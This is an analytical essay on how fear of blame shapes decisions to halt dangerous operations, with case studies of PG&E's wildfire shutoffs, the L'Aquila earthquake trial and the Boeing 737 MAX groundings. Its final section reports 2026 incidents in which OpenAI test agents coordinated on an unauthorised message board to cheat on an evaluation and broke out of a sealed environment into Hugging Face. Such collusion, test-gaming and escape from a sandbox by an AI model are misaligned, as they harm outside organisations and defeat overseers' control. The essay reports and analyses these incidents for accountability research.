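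These results all concern blame by the public, not how officials behave. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or examine their decisions. Their closest evidence is a survey of 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, who professionally weigh probabilities against consequences. The analysts' budget priorities correlated much more strongly with ratings of blame (r = 0.63) than with ratings of likelihood (r = 0.23). But the analysts did not expect to be blamed themselves, so their answers may only show that people want to prevent the attacks they would find unforgivable.

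If officials do let public blame guide them, they will take more precautions against dangers that upset people than against less upsetting ones with the same expected harm. McGraw also suspects that exaggerating a danger is safer for officials than playing it down. In a 2011 WYSO radio report on Hurricane Irene, he said people don't become as outraged over hype as they do when officials tell them they are safe and their houses are then destroyed. This is plausible for a storm warning, which inconveniences most people for a day or two. The lasting resentment in Guadeloupe suggests that the same may not be true of an evacuation that lasts months.

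### Accountability and the status quo

Experiments on accountability come closer to the question, because participants have to answer for a choice. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) describes experiments that asked people whether a drug with harmful side effects was acceptable for the American market. Participants were less willing to accept a given risk if the drug was not yet on sale, and even less willing if they felt accountable for the decision. When a drug that was not yet on sale carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

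Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to two tendencies that reinforce each other. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they want to avoid blame from identifiable people whom a change would hurt. Accountable participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they were not just being lazy. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) make a similar argument about real decisions. They contend that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about delaying useful ones, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this imbalance worse.

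The participants were reluctant to start something new, but they tolerated more risk from a drug already on sale, which is more like a running plant. The results therefore don't show that accountability makes people more willing to halt something already under way. If shutdown decisions work the same way, fear of blame could make officials slow to close a running plant and equally slow to reopen a closed one. Tetlock and Boettger did not test this on plants, and an accident elsewhere might change what people regard as the status quo.

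### Who the audience is, and what it will judge

The effect of accountability also depends on what people know about their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, proposed that people who know the audience's views, and have not already committed to a position, will take the easy course and adopt one the audience will accept. When people don't know what the audience thinks, they tend to consider the problem more thoroughly and even-handedly. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability can also lead people to defend their existing beliefs more stubbornly.

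For an official deciding whether to halt a plant, the easy course is to keep it open if her minister plainly wants that. If she has already assured the public that the plant is safe, she may dismiss new warnings. She has most reason to weigh the evidence carefully when she has made no commitment and cannot tell how a future inquiry will judge her decision. An official who expects hindsight bias, however, knows roughly how an inquiry will judge it if there is a disaster.

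Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). In a 2003 follow-up, they set out when accountability reduces bias in judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

The effect of expecting blame depends partly on whether people expect to be judged on their methods or their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most experiments favour process accountability, in which people are judged on their methods. It has led people to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and be less swayed by past spending when deciding how much more to put into failing projects. The last result is relevant to shutdowns because the owners of a dangerous plant may also be reluctant to abandon a large investment, although the experiments did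 not involve danger.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over fully to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which methods their judges would approve of, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees normally know which procedures are approved, and may follow one even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have treated people in the process groups with more respect, for instance by inviting them to an interview, which could account for some of the improvement.

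Outcome accountability did better in a ten-month forecasting tournament with thousands of participants. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters judged on both their methods and their results were more accurate than those judged only on their methods, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on their results. But the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and learn from their mistakes, while a plant manager may never see the accident whose probability she is trying to estimate.

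### Anticipating one's own verdict

Even without an outside reviewer, people seem to consider how they will later feel about a decision. In nine experiments, Lewis and Simmons (*Prospective Outcome Bias*) found that people will do more to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high.

The first experiment showed that people judge a purchase by a result it did not affect. Its 403 participants imagined paying $10 for ten extra tickets in a 100-ticket raffle for a $200 gift card. In one version, they won with a ticket they already had, and in the other they lost. The average rating of the purchase was 4.59 out of 7 after winning and 3.18 after losing.

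In the second experiment, 158 people in a laboratory could improve their chances in real prize draws by repeatedly typing "ab". For a $5 gift card, 110 repetitions would raise the chance of winning by 12 percentage points, from 3% to 15% for some participants and from 85% to 97% for others. Across all the prizes, the odds that a participant agreed to type were about 3.5 times as high when the chance of winning was already high.

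Lewis and Simmons suggest that the amount people will pay depends partly on the improvement and partly on how good their chances will then be:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × gain in expected value + w × final expected value

Here w is the weight people give to the likely outcome. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, someone would pay $2.60 to raise the chance of winning from 80% to 90%, but only $1.20 to raise it from 10% to 20%.

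The same pattern appeared in hypothetical cases where the aim was to avoid something bad, such as a patient's death or a costly new regulation. This suggests that people might pay too much for precautions against rare accidents, because a good result is already likely and will make the expense seem worthwhile. The raffle winners approved of their purchase even though they knew it had been unnecessary, and an official might likewise approve of a cheap but needless precaution. A halt that costs hundreds of millions may be judged more harshly, since its cost may be the only thing anyone notices afterwards.

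The bias that Lewis and Simmons studied also differs from fear of blame, because their participants expected to judge themselves, and nobody else was going to hold them responsible. But its link to outcome bias is fairly strong. In another experiment, people who expected to feel the same about a decision whether it succeeded or failed showed no preference for improving chances that were already good.

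### Defensive decisions by managers

In surveys, many managers admit to making defensive decisions at work. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"). On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

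Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated failures as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit (r = −0.31). This fits the idea that blame causes defensiveness, but a survey cannot establish causation. Managers who dislike their teams may be more inclined to report both blame and defensive decisions.

The 2.5 figure probably overstates how often fear of blame changes a decision. When the researchers asked for examples, the most common type was avoiding conflict (35%), followed by giving in to pressure from superiors (19%). Some examples involved a lack of staff or motivation, which has little to do with blame. But managers may not have admitted to every defensive decision, and those with the most to hide may not have taken part.

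The examples also include two defensive decisions that left things as they were, although the managers could see that this was doing damage. One manager wanted to avoid a confrontation, so he kept a senior colleague whom he expected to harm the team. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another office kept a bad computer contractor because finding a new one would have taken effort.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 315 managers responded to invented workplace scenarios. It tested the effects of psychological safety, the feeling that one can take risks or speak up without being blamed, and of leaders' honesty and consistency. According to a summary in *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), neither factor made a significant difference alone. When people did not feel safe,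 about 18% made the most defensive choices under a dishonest leader, compared with 12% under an honest one. The choices were hypothetical, but the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier survey.

The managers estimated that 20% of their own important decisions were defensive, compared with 34% of their colleagues'. They valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best option. Artinger and colleagues estimate that the organisation loses 10.8% of its annual revenue this way. That is close to the loss implied by the managers' figure for their colleagues (34% × 30%, or about 10%), but their figure for themselves implies a loss of only 6% (20% × 30%). The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether people overestimate how often their colleagues decide defensively or underestimate how often they do so themselves.

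A strong wish to serve the public may not prevent defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022), a survey of 144 German public financial managers, found no significant direct relationship between public service motivation and defensive decisions.

### Doctors and unnecessary tests

Doctors often protect themselves from blame by ordering extra tests and treatment. In a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 American doctors said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering scans, antibiotics or surgery that the patient did not need. This figure includes everyone who does it at all, so it doesn't measure how often they do it.

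Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine vary widely. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2009 figure from the company Jackson Healthcare of 30% of American health spending. Mello and colleagues put the cost at about $46 billion a year in 2010, only a few per cent of spending. Doctors may find it hard to tell which tests they order out of fear and which out of ordinary caution, and they order many tests for both reasons.

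Ordering an unnecessary scan is a poor model for ordering a shutdown. The doctor loses almost nothing by ordering the scan, somebody else usually pays for it, and the patient may be grateful, whereas an official who closes a power station has to face the workers, customers and ministers who suffer from the closure.

### The option easiest to justify

A defensive choice can be risky rather than cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought certain assets were overvalued but bought them because everyone else was. If the investment failed, they could point out that their competitors had made the same mistake.

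The easiest shutdown decision to justify depends on the rules and on what other people are doing. If a written rule requires a halt above a certain reading, an official who halts can point to the rule. If similar plants have kept running through similar warnings, a halt is harder to explain. Asking for another study, which lets a running plant keep operating in the meantime, may be easier to defend than deciding either to halt or to continue. It resembles the delay that Tetlock and Boettger observed.

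In experiments, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel stuck more firmly than other people to policies presented as the status quo. They were also more inclined to persist with failing projects after spending money on them. Neither result shows that fear of blame was the cause, but both tendencies would make politicians less likely to halt something already under way.

### Rare and very costly halts

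Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes experiments or everyday decisions. Students lose nothing if an experimenter disagrees with them, and managers make dozens of staffing decisions in a career but may never order a major halt. The 950 German managers described about 9,500 important decisions in total. If one such decision in 10,000 were a major halt, we would expect the survey to include about one.

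Another difficulty is that most accountability experiments compare people who have to justify themselves with people who don't. Officials in charge of dangerous plants always have to justify themselves, so the question is whether they act differently when they expect hindsight to distort the review. *The Choice of Schrödinger's Cat*, a conference paper, addresses this more directly. According to its title, whether accountable people expect their judges to know the outcome affects their risk-taking. But even a clear effect on ordinary risks might not carry over to a choice between a certain, very large loss and a small chance of catastrophe.

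In a better test, researchers would give experienced plant managers or regulators the same warning and ask whether they would halt operations. Half would expect a reviewer who knows only what they knew, and half would expect one who also knows what happened. The researchers would have to vary the cost of the halt and whether anyone could later find out that it was unnecessary, because the threshold model suggests that these conditions can reverse the effect.

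## Have officials halted more readily after others were blamed?

Californian power companies, Italian civil protection officials and the American aviation regulator all became quicker to call a halt or raise an alarm after they, or others like them, were blamed for a disaster. It is much harder to show that blame caused the change, because each disaster also revealed new facts about the danger, and the rules, the finances or the cost of a halt often changed at the same time.

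California offers the best evidence, because its power companies have made the same kind of shutdown decision many times. But Californian law generally makes a power company pay for fires its equipment starts, even if its decisions were reasonable, so a fair review might have had much the same effect as a biased one.

### What a sequence can prove

Suppose a company keeps its plant running, an accident follows and a court punishes the managers. Another company then shuts its plant down at the next warning. Its managers may have wanted to avoid the same punishment. But they have also learned that such accidents happen, and sensible managers would act on that even if the court had punished nobody. In the threshold model, blame lowers the probability of an accident at which an official halts, and new information raises her estimate of that probability, so either can lead her to halt when she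 would otherwise have refused.

Dates can rule out some explanations, because a rule that came into force after a halt cannot have caused it. To test whether fear of blame led to a halt, a researcher would need a comparison, such as two companies that faced the same weather and knew the same facts, when only one had reason to fear blame. The researcher would also need to find the cases in which blame made no difference. These attract little attention, because nothing newsworthy happens when a manager reads about a conviction and carries on as before.

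### PG&E and the Camp Fire

In high winds, a broken power line can set fire to dry vegetation. Cutting the power in advance removes that danger, but leaves people without refrigeration, telephones or medical devices. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California, made several such decisions in 2018 and 2019, including the four below. A customer in the table is an account, usually a household or a business, so more people were affected than the number of customers listed.

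| Date | What PG&E did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Cut power to about 60,000 customers | Protests, and no fire |
| 8 November 2018 | Left the power on after warning about 70,000 customers | The Camp Fire, which killed 85 people |
| 9–12 October 2019 | Cut power to about 729,000 customers | An emergency hearing before regulators |
| 26 October–1 November 2019 | Cut power to as many as 975,000 customers | An investigation and, in 2021, a $106 million penalty for how PG&E had carried out that autumn's shutoffs |

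Utility Dive's *De-energize and DERs* suggests that PG&E left the power on in November 2018 with the October protests "still echoing". Steven Weissman, a former lawyer for the state regulator, thinks the company's pride in reliable service may also have played a part (Worth and Pinchin, 2019, *After Deadly Fire, Regulators and Consumers Question PG&E Blackouts*). Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with evidence from inside the company.

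PG&E cited the weather to explain why it had not cut the power. Its criteria for a shutoff included forecasts of sustained winds above about 25 mph and gusts above about 45 mph. Utility Dive reports that some local forecasts met those figures, but that PG&E said conditions had improved by the afternoon of 8 November. According to Claims Journal (2018), the company made its final decision not to cut power more than six hours after the fire had started. Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn't Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California's Deadliest Wildfire* reports that a weather station near Paradise, the town the fire destroyed, had recorded a gust of 52 mph hours before anyone reported the fire.

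Yet a shutoff would probably not have prevented the fire, because a 115-kilovolt transmission line started it and PG&E's programme covered only the smaller distribution lines that carry power to local customers. One of those smaller lines also failed nearby, but 12 minutes after the fire began, according to Carrier Management (2018). PG&E told KQED that it would have switched off this second line if the weather had met its criteria.

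Frank Pitre, a lawyer suing PG&E, said the company's report confirmed that it could have shut off the power in comparable weather. That is true of the distribution lines, but the most important decisions came earlier, when PG&E left transmission lines out of the shutoff programme and kept using such an old line. As at Buncefield, hindsight can make the last chance to prevent a disaster look more decisive than it was.

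### Why the 2019 shutoffs were so large

The largest shutoff of 2019 affected about 16 times as many customers as the one in October 2018. An obvious explanation is that PG&E feared having to pay for another fire. It had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in liabilities from the Camp Fire and other disasters. Worth and Pinchin report that both rescue plans let financiers renegotiate or withdraw if PG&E started another fire that burned more than 500 buildings. Jared Ellias, a bankruptcy expert, described the company's reasoning as "Is there a chance of fire? Turn it off". PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, told regulators that safety was the only reason.

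A rough calculation shows how strong the financial incentive was. Moody's Analytics put the economic cost of the first few days of outages at between $400 million and $600 million. If a fire would cost $30 billion, a shutoff costing $500 million is worth ordering when it prevents a fire with a probability of at least

0.5 / 30 ≈ 1.7%

PG&E bore little of that cost. It said it did not compensate customers for losses in safety shutoffs, and later estimated its unrealised revenue from shutoffs in all of 2019 at $13.8 million. Dividing this by $30 billion gives a threshold of only about 0.05%. The $30 billion covers several fires, so both thresholds are too low for a single fire. But their ratio is about 36 to 1 however much a fire costs, so a company that considered only its own money would have cut power far too readily.

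However, the liability law was the same in November 2018, when PG&E left the power on, so the law alone cannot explain the change. PG&E may have underestimated the danger before the Camp Fire, or its managers may have taken the liability more seriously after it bankrupted the company. The new financing clause may also have contributed.

The scope of PG&E's shutoff programme had also changed. In a report on an early October 2019 shutoff, PG&E wrote that from the 2019 fire season the programme covered transmission as well as distribution lines in areas of high fire danger. Switching off one transmission line can cut power to many communities, including some with little fire risk of their own, so this change could have made shutoffs much larger even if PG&E's tolerance for risk had stayed the same. The change also closed a gap that the Camp Fire had exposed, and a company might do that whether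 or not anyone blamed it. The winds of late October 2019 were also exceptionally strong.

New rules are a weaker explanation for the increase, because they permitted large shutoffs and required companies to prepare for them but left PG&E to decide when to cut the power. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) rejected San Diego Gas & Electric's proposal for precautionary shutoffs in 2009 but issued shutoff rules for that company in 2012. It extended them to PG&E and the state's other investor-owned electric companies in July 2018, before either of PG&E's 2018 decisions. After the 2017 fires, the state also required companies to produce wildfire plans. Worth, Pinchin and Sullivan (2020) report in *Deflect, Delay, Defer* that PG&E's first such plan, submitted in February 2019, relied heavily on shutoffs.

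PG&E's earlier conduct suggests that fear of liability can also make a company less careful. When safety campaigners proposed that power companies report every fire their equipment started, PG&E objected that this could create new legal liabilities. It also called earlier efforts to collect such data a waste of time, so liability was not its only concern. The CPUC did not require full reporting until 2014. The liability objection fits Madarász's prediction that people who fear a biased review will avoid information that could later count against them.

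### Blame for cutting power and blame for doing it badly

*Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (Poirier, 2021) imposed the $106 million penalty for how PG&E handled cutting the power, not for the decision to cut it. The company's website had failed for most of the shutoff of 9–12 October, its maps were inaccurate, and emergency agencies could not get into its data portals. PG&E had also failed to warn about 50,000 customers, and about 1,100 customers with medical needs for electricity, before cutting their power. It had already credited customers with $86 million at the governor's demand, so the penalty added only about $20 million.

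An official who expects this sort of blame can still halt if she prepares well, but larger halts tend to produce more mistakes. By its own count, PG&E failed to notify 3.0% of customers in that shutoff and 2.7% in the one that began on 26 October, which was more than 20,000 accounts each time. A company that cannot improve its notices quickly could reduce the number of failures by cutting power to fewer people. Blame for poor execution may therefore discourage large halts somewhat, even if reviewers accept the reason for them.

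In a separate ruling on the decision to shut off power, *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, DeAngelis (2021) found that PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had all largely failed to identify the dangers of a blackout and weigh them against the danger of fire. They had overlooked obvious risks to schoolchildren, businesses and people who relied on electricity for medical reasons. As a result, they may have shut off power more often than necessary.

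This criticism concerned how the companies made their decisions. It did not depend on whether a fire would have started, and it did not identify any particular shutoff as a mistake. According to RCRC, an association of rural counties, an earlier report by the regulator's staff had not assessed whether the decisions to cut power were reasonable, because that would have required a much larger inquiry.

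The CPUC was reluctant to fine the companies for decisions made in dangerous and changing conditions. Instead, it barred them from recovering revenue lost in future shutoffs from customers until they showed that they were weighing the harms properly. This made shutoffs more expensive for the companies, as a regulator would do if it thought they were halting too readily. But at the 2019 level, it would have cost PG&E $13.8 million a year, a trivial amount beside its liability for fires. The CPUC's penalties for fires were also much larger. PG&E agreed to a penalty of more than $1.68 billion for the 2017 and 2018 fires, and a CPUC judge recommended raising it to $2.1 billion, Utility Dive reported.

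California's Supreme Court then blocked a claim that could have greatly increased the cost of a halt. Anthony Gantner, a customer, sought $2.5 billion on behalf of everyone who had lost power in the 2019 shutoffs, arguing that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its network for decades. In Liu (2023), *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, the court held that the suit would interfere with the CPUC's supervision of shutoffs, partly because the threat of damages might influence decisions that companies were supposed to base only on public safety. The court left open whether customers could sue over a shutoff that broke the CPUC's rules.

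The court's concern is reasonable, but liability for fires can distort the decision too. The CPUC has forbidden companies to cut power solely to reduce their own liability. Violations would be hard to detect, since a shutoff that protects the company from liability usually also protects the public from fire.

PG&E cut back on shutoffs after the public anger of 2019. Its estimated unrealised revenue from them fell to $4.9 million in 2020, about a third of the 2019 figure. Both rulings came in 2021, so neither can have caused the fall, although the investigations had begun in November 2019. The weather may have been milder, and PG&E was dividing its network into smaller sections, which would let each shutoff affect fewer people without the company accepting more risk.

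### Edison and the Eaton Fire

Southern California Edison's record is a partial test of whether blaming one company makes another quicker to shut off power, because Edison had seen PG&E go bankrupt over fires. Southern California Edison (2026) reports 12 shutoff events in 2020 and eight in 2023. These figures include events in which Edison activated its shutoff plans but cut nobody's power, and they depend heavily on the weather. Still, they give no sign that PG&E's punishment made Edison steadily quicker to halt.

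On 7 January 2025, the Eaton Fire started in the hills above Los Angeles during a severe windstorm. It killed at least 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings, according to Pasadena Now (2026). The utility Edison had already cut power to distribution lines just west of Eaton Canyon but left the transmission lines in the canyon on. Steven Powell, then head of Edison, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the company usually considered switching off transmission lines at winds of 60 to 80 mph, and that its readings had been lower. At about 6 p.m., roughly ten minutes before the first report of the fire, a gust at Edison's monitoring site in the canyon reached 59 mph.

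Bloomberg's *Edison Move to Keep LA Power Lines Operating Draws Scrutiny* reported that within about a week, three lawsuits had criticised Edison for not switching everything off. A later *Complaint for Damages* (2025) called the choice reckless. Any threshold produces readings just below it, and almost none are followed by a fire, but in hindsight a reading of 59 mph looks like a narrow miss that should have prompted action. A fairer criticism is that the threshold was too high or the measurements were too poor. Van Derbeken reports that state officials had told Edison in 2022 that it needed to track the weather more frequently.

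Investigators concluded in August 2026 that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower had started the fire. Insurance Journal's *Edison Rejects Blame for LA Fire Tied to Tower Idle Since 1971* (2026) reports Edison's argument that the tower had been idle since 1971 and so falls outside the rule that makes power companies pay without proof of fault. Insurance Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026) reports that a judge tentatively refused to hold Edison automatically liable before a trial. As of August, the first trial was due in January 2027 and limited to eight households, though Daily Journal's *Edison plans bid to delay first Eaton Fire bellwether trial* (2026) reported that Edison would seek a delay. Anything Edison changed in 2025 was therefore a response to the fire, the lawsuits and the prospect of a verdict, since no verdict had yet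 been reached.

The number of customers who lost power rose sharply around the time of the fire. The customer figures in the table come from LAist.

| Year | Edison's shutoff events | Customers who lost power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | About 34,000 |
| 2024 | 20 | About 137,000 |
| 2025 | 14 | Nearly 526,000 by 1 August |

The increase began a year before the Eaton Fire. Two very large shutoffs in January 2025 also contributed to that year's total. Southern California Edison's *SCE PSPS Post Event Report* (2025) describes the first as the largest in the company's history. Edison had redrawn its maps of high fire danger to include another 130,000 customers, and two wet years had left more vegetation to burn.

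Edison's forecast is better evidence of a lower threshold. For 2025, the company lowered the level of fire danger at which it would consider a shutoff. In an August 2025 presentation, Southern California Edison (2025) estimated that the new criteria would mean 20–40% more shutoff days, with events up to twice as large, if the weather was similar to that of 2024. Because this comparison holds the weather fixed, the increase reflects the new criteria. But the reason for the change can't be inferred from the forecast, since a company that had just seen how destructive a fire could be might have lowered its threshold even if no one had sued.

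The shutoffs soon drew criticism. The state's Public Advocates Office found that Edison had failed to send 307,211 required notices during the January emergency, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. In October 2025, Alice Reynolds, then president of the CPUC, told Edison to run its updated programme with minimal impact on customers and left open the possibility of enforcement (Reynolds, 2025). Powell (2025) replied that Edison had not always carried out shutoffs as well as people expected.

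Edison's 2026 plan is mainly to insulate or bury lines, because lines that can withstand stronger winds need fewer shutoffs. For 22 circuits that had lost power repeatedly in 2025, Edison estimated how much less often winds would have passed the shutoff level over the previous two years if the work had been complete. For about half of them, the estimated reduction was roughly 90% or more. Edison calls this method backcasting. Researchers could use it to apply PG&E's 2018 criteria to the weather of October 2019 and estimate how much of the increase came from stronger winds and how much from new criteria.

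A briefing for the California State Assembly notes that the neighbouring city utility, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, did not make precautionary shutoffs at the time of the January 2025 storm. It too had had years to observe PG&E's troubles. Its territory and network differ from Edison's, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that blame for one company's fires does not make every other company adopt shutoffs.

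### L'Aquila and Garfagnana

On 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila in central Italy. Small tremors had worried residents for months, and a technician had been predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. Six days before the earthquake, the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government, met in the town. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and agreed with a suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine. In fact, small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake.

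In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge criticized them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring people without good reason. Some families who would normally have gone outside after a tremor had stayed indoors and died. Many news reports treated the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed this a year later.

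The alert in Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, came between the convictions and the acquittals. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck the area on 25 January 2013. On 31 January, Italy's earthquake institute told the Civil Protection Department that further shocks were possible. The department passed the message on, and mayors advised people to leave their homes for the night. Thousands did, and no strong earthquake followed.

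The timing and the way the warning passed from one person to the next both fit the idea that the convictions made officials more cautious. A scientist or official who passes on an uncertain warning protects himself from blame if disaster strikes, but the next person must then act on it or explain why not. By the time it reaches a mayor, he can hardly tell people to stay in bed, however small the danger.

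There are other good explanations, however. An earthquake of magnitude 4.8 temporarily makes another strong one more likely, and Garfagnana had suffered a deadly earthquake in 1920. After L'Aquila, an international commission had also advised Italy to give the public regular information about short-term earthquake risks. Most tellingly, officials had been willing to risk a false alarm in the same valley long before the L'Aquila trial. In January 1985 the civil protection minister, Giuseppe Zamberletti, ordered people there out of their homes after a moderate tremor. No larger earthquake followed that alert either.

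If fear of conviction had been the main cause, caution should have weakened after the acquittals. The Major Risks Commission showed little sign of this. In January 2017, during another series of earthquakes in central Italy, it publicly warned that further strong shocks were possible. But De Bernardinis's conviction still stood, and experts may have concluded that warning the public was still safer for them than reassuring it.

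Blame can also drive people away from such decisions. The day after the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission, saying it could not work calmly under those conditions. A study that counted only alerts would miss this effect. If experienced advisers leave, officials may receive worse advice about when to raise an alarm, which could lead to too many alarms or too few.

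### Two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reminded pilots how to regain control but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

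A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and Europe's followed on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding it on 12 March, but did so the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. In a September 2020 report, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee accused Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety after the first crash.

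The estimate of 15 crashes is a weaker case for grounding the aircraft in 2018 than it sounds, because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If each flew for 30 years, this would be roughly one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years of service. At that rate, with about 350 aircraft flying, the chance of another crash within five months would be about 1.5%. This amounts to two or three expected deaths, which may not have justified the very high cost of grounding the fleet.

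The FAA had better reason to doubt the estimate than to ground the fleet because of it. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the analysis assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews had failed. Neither had received the FAA's reminder, and two flights are a small sample, but they hardly support a failure rate of one in 100. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a second crash within five months would rise to about 14%. The FAA could have questioned the one-in-100 assumption in December 2018, without hindsight.

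The FAA acted much faster on the next serious MAX emergency. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of panel the next day. Airlines soon found loose bolts on other aircraft, and investigators later concluded that the Alaska panel had lacked the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

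The memory of 2019 may well have influenced this decision. The FAA had been the last major regulator to ground the MAX, so it had strong reasons not to hesitate again. Congress had also passed a law in December 2020 tightening the certification of new aircraft, but it dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs rather than when it grounds aircraft.

But the decision in 2024 was much easier. The aircraft had landed with a hole in its side, so investigators could examine the fault at once, whereas in 2018 they had to work from wreckage on the seabed and recorded flight data. The order covered fewer aircraft, and the FAA at first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. Although the grounding lasted about three weeks, nobody had to redesign the software. Once inspectors found loose bolts elsewhere, the FAA also had evidence that the halt was necessary, which people who order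 precautionary halts rarely get.

The FAA had also acted quickly before the MAX crashes. In January 2013, it grounded the Boeing 787 in the United States on the day of the model's second battery failure in nine days, though neither failure had killed anyone. The FAA was quick in 2013, slow in 2018 and quick again in 2024. Differences in how visible the fault was could explain that pattern at least as well as fear of blame could.

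## What have reviews of the 2026 AI incidents said about stopping sooner?

Reviews of the 2026 AI incidents have said little about whether OpenAI and Anthropic should have stopped sooner. AI models that the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most reviews explain why the models did this or which safeguards were missing. California comes closest, alleging in a lawsuit that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, but no court has ruled on the claim.

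### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in what should have been a sealed environment. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help, KQED reported. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

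METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt, writes in a piece with the same title (2026) that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

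The transcripts are useful for a review because memory can't distort them, but they record what the agents did rather than what OpenAI's managers knew. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. The investigators therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner, which depends largely on the preceding weeks.

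The reviews' findings suggest two points at which a halt might have helped. One was on 8 July, when an agent set up the message board and more than 50 agents were posting on it within a few hours. Anyone watching could have ended the test then. The other was earlier, during training. OpenAI said in a conference presentation that agents had been using such boards in training since May.

It is unclear when OpenAI's staff found out about the earlier boards. If they knew in May, they had a warning that agents were cooperating in ways nobody had approved, though they might have grown used to it, as Dillon and Tinsley found people do with near misses. If they learned of the boards only after the attack, the boards are evidence of poor monitoring, not of a decision to carry on despite a warning.

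OpenAI also published its own technical report, but the investigators did not see it beforehand or check its claims. A month earlier, in the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had called for deeper investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions are what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them, so even these investigations might not cover when people should have intervened.

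### The warnings in California's complaint

State officials began to judge OpenAI before they had much evidence. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited news reports about the attack. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena and described the subject of the new investigation as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which an investigation would normally have to establish.

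California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The table lists the main warnings and findings the complaint relies on. The last row comes from Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

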